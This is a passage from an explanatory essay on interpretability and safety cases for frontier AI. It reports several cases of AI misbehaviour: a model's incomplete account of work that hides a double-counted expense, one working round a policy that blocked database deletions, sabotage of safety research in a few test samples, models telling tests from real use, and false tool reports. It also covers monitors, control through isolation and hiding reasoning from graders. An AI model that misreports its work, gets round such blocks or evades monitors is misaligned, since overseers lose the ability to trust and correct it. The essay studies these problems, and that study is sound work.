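Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) analyses the model's internals with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short description. An investigator based on Claude reads these descriptions alongside the transcript and looks for anything that conflicts with the model's stated reasoning or is missing from it. Anthropic ran this process "at scale" on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

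In one transcript, a model was auditing expenses. A receipt broke two overlapping rules, and the model noticed that adding both charges would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task didn't mention a grader. In its final report, the model gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

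In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. The model considered asking the user to run the deletion but used a workaround instead. The descriptions suggested that, just before it acted, the model represented the user as having approved, although the user had not.

Both findings go beyond the visible text and show what the model may have represented, but they don't show what caused its action. The model might have left out the overlap even if it hadn't represented a grader. Testing this would require intervening on that representation or using a graph to trace the omission back to it. The descriptions also come from a language model, which can misinterpret an activation or make up plausible details.

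The recurring themes are closer to a list of behaviors to investigate than to estimates of how often Opus 5 does these things. The transcripts had already raised suspicion, and most came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released.

The card includes the analysis in a part about whether the assessment is reliable, to check whether a model could have fooled the behavioural tests. In external testing, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 could tell the institute's test scenarios from closely matched records of real use 95% of the time when asked to compare them. In the institute's sabotage test, the model continued an attempt to compromise safety research in 2 of 1,482 samples. The institute says it can't be confident that this low rate would hold outside testing, partly because a model might recognize a test and act on that without saying so.

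Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low", largely because it had given the same rating to Claude Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall, and found no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5. The analysis of internals could have weakened that conclusion by revealing a hidden problem. It didn't reveal one, but this adds only a little support.

### Interpretability in a safety case

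Other industries combine such evidence more formally, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Both "acceptably" and "in a given context" limit the claim. A safety case for a sales assistant could depend on what the assistant can access and who reviews its answers, as well as on the model itself.

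Finding a dangerous mechanism would be strong evidence against the claim that a model is safe, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find one with their methods is only modest evidence of safety.

A search that finds nothing wrong with a model can be only modest evidence that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a search finds the problem in a quarter of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to 7.7%. If the search could find the problem in 95% of dangerous models, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. The value of finding nothing therefore depends on the detection rate, and nobody knows that rate for problems that arise on their own. Researchers can measure it on problems they plant, as in the hidden-goal study, but those may be easier to find.

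OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

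The technical parts of the guidelines cover training the model to be aligned, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the measures, which include correcting training tasks that reward cheating, securing the isolated environments where models run, and automatically pausing a run if nobody responds to an urgent alert. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read this reasoning.

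Interpretability is not one of the three parts. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the guidelines, says researchers would run targeted ablation or resampling experiments on the training process to understand how a misaligned behaviour arose. The same news report describes a requirement that could help with any kind of evidence. Someone outside the team that wrote a safety case has to write a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If a case cited attribution graphs, the dissenting report would be a natural place to ask how many graphs had failed.

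By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It explains that OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A safety argument based on isolation can work without anyone understanding the model, as long as the isolation holds. Once a model has access to users and tools, OpenAI expects alignment and controls on the system around the model to matter more. Evidence about the model's mechanisms would then be more useful, but it would have to cover a much wider range of inputs.

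Monitoring depends on what a model reveals in its reasoning and actions. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch it, but a model may also write reasoning that doesn't match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues give a small example of this in a case of motivated reasoning, where the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Researchers could use attribution graphs to test a sample of written explanations and see when monitors can trust them.

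OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organizations assess its work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and have access to safety case documents.

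Apollo's assignment is closer to testing a safety case, because OpenAI has stated the claims Apollo will assess. These include claims that training did not reward attempts to subvert OpenAI's intentions, that models have not made such attempts during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Each is narrower than "the model never deceives anyone". The claim about internal use, for example, concerns a finite record that investigators can search.

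Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the arrangement provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The engagements are short, and the assessors can speak only to some of the staff. Access matters especially for interpretability, because building an attribution graph requires the model's weights and activations.

### What different researchers expect

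Researchers disagree about whether today's explanations are early steps towards general knowledge of a model or will always be partial.

Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate organisms, and biologists needed microscopes before they could see what there was to explain. The researchers think training has likewise produced intricate mechanisms, and that a field that still lacks settled concepts should begin by describing them. They expect better methods to replace cross-layer transcoders and regard the present failures as a guide to what those methods must do. On this view, a case study is useful beyond its own prompt because it shows what kinds of mechanism exist. Olah, in the same tradition, hopes to break broad statements about a model down into many narrow ones about circuits.

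In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models and sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Meeting that goal would be a large advance on current methods, but detecting most problems would not show that a particular model has none.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that neither internal analysis nor behavioural testing is likely to detect deception with high reliability in very capable systems, partly because showing that a model isn't deceptive means proving a negative. He still thinks interpretability is worthwhile as one of several imperfect checks.

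Later that year, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from problems that matter for safety, chooses tasks on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. Under this approach, a probe that detects one dangerous behaviour could be more valuable than a detailed graph, even if the probe explained much less.

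The Alignment Research Center believes that more case studies would not be enough, because researchers lack a theory of how to get from a network's structure to a claim about its behaviour.

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, are more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that finding a dangerous plan inside a model would not give developers a way to build an equally capable model without one. He also warned that if they kept training until they detected nothing dangerous, they might only make the model's dangerous reasoning harder to detect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare current AI alignment to alchemy. They see no reason to expect that, without a better theory, methods that work on today's models will still work on much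 more capable ones.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott question the reverse-engineering programme itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that studying a large model's smallest parts will lead to an understanding of the whole, because the model may be too complex to summarize in terms a person can grasp. They recommend working from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns of activity across the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

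Anthropic's recent practice doesn't fit neatly into any one of these positions. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders describe what a model represents without tracing each step, which is closer to the top-down approach. But Anthropic returned to using an attribution graph when it investigated why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result.

### Where they disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how much safety requires. If the aim is to lower risk, a partial check is worth having whenever it catches something other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a search of the internals misses 75%. If their failures are independent, together they miss only 15%. If the search catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, the figure remains 20%.

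The published cases provide little evidence about which is closer to the truth. Automated tests had found the false tool reports before Anthropic made a graph, and behavioural monitoring had flagged the Opus 5 transcripts before the autoencoder described them. In both, the internal analysis explained a suspicious case rather than discovering one. A stronger demonstration would be if internal analysis found a serious problem in a model that had passed every behavioural test, and the model's behaviour then confirmed it.

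For someone who thinks that a single failure of a very capable model could be irreversible, even 15% is far too high, and adding more checks of this kind may not help if the model can learn to evade them all. Nanda and the writers at MIRI disagree on this point, so they could agree on the detection rate of every current method and still disagree about whether to build the model.

Another disagreement is about whether mechanisms recur. The biological approach is most promising if a few mechanisms account for a model's behaviour on many inputs, since each discovery then applies widely. The evidence from prompt families is mixed. In the hidden-goal model, the bias feature was active in every conversation tested, but the chocolate habit had a separate pathway that nobody would have predicted from the general goal. An auditor who fully understood the goal would therefore still not have known everything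 that training had done.

A finding about one version of a model also remains useful only if the same mechanisms recur in other versions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked that a sparse autoencoder trained on one version still reconstructed the activations of others about as well. That is encouraging for small changes during training. But the MIRI writers worry about much larger changes in ability, and a check on neighbouring versions offers little reassurance about those.

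Researchers still disagree about whether more work will shrink the unexplained part of a model. Lindsey and colleagues think researchers can explain the rest by working on the known limitations. Nanda expects some error to remain in any method, and Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that much of a model has no short explanation. Larger dictionaries have so far reduced the unexplained part only slowly, which supports the sceptics if researchers keep using the same units. It is weaker evidence against the whole programme, because a better kind of unit might explain much more with the same effort. The Alignment Research Center could accept that no short explanation exists, since its explanations don't have to be short enough for people to understand.

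Researchers could test whether understanding is improving by choosing a few hundred prompts at random and trying to explain the same ones with each new method. For each method, they would measure the share of prompts they could explain and the share of each graph that still came from error nodes.
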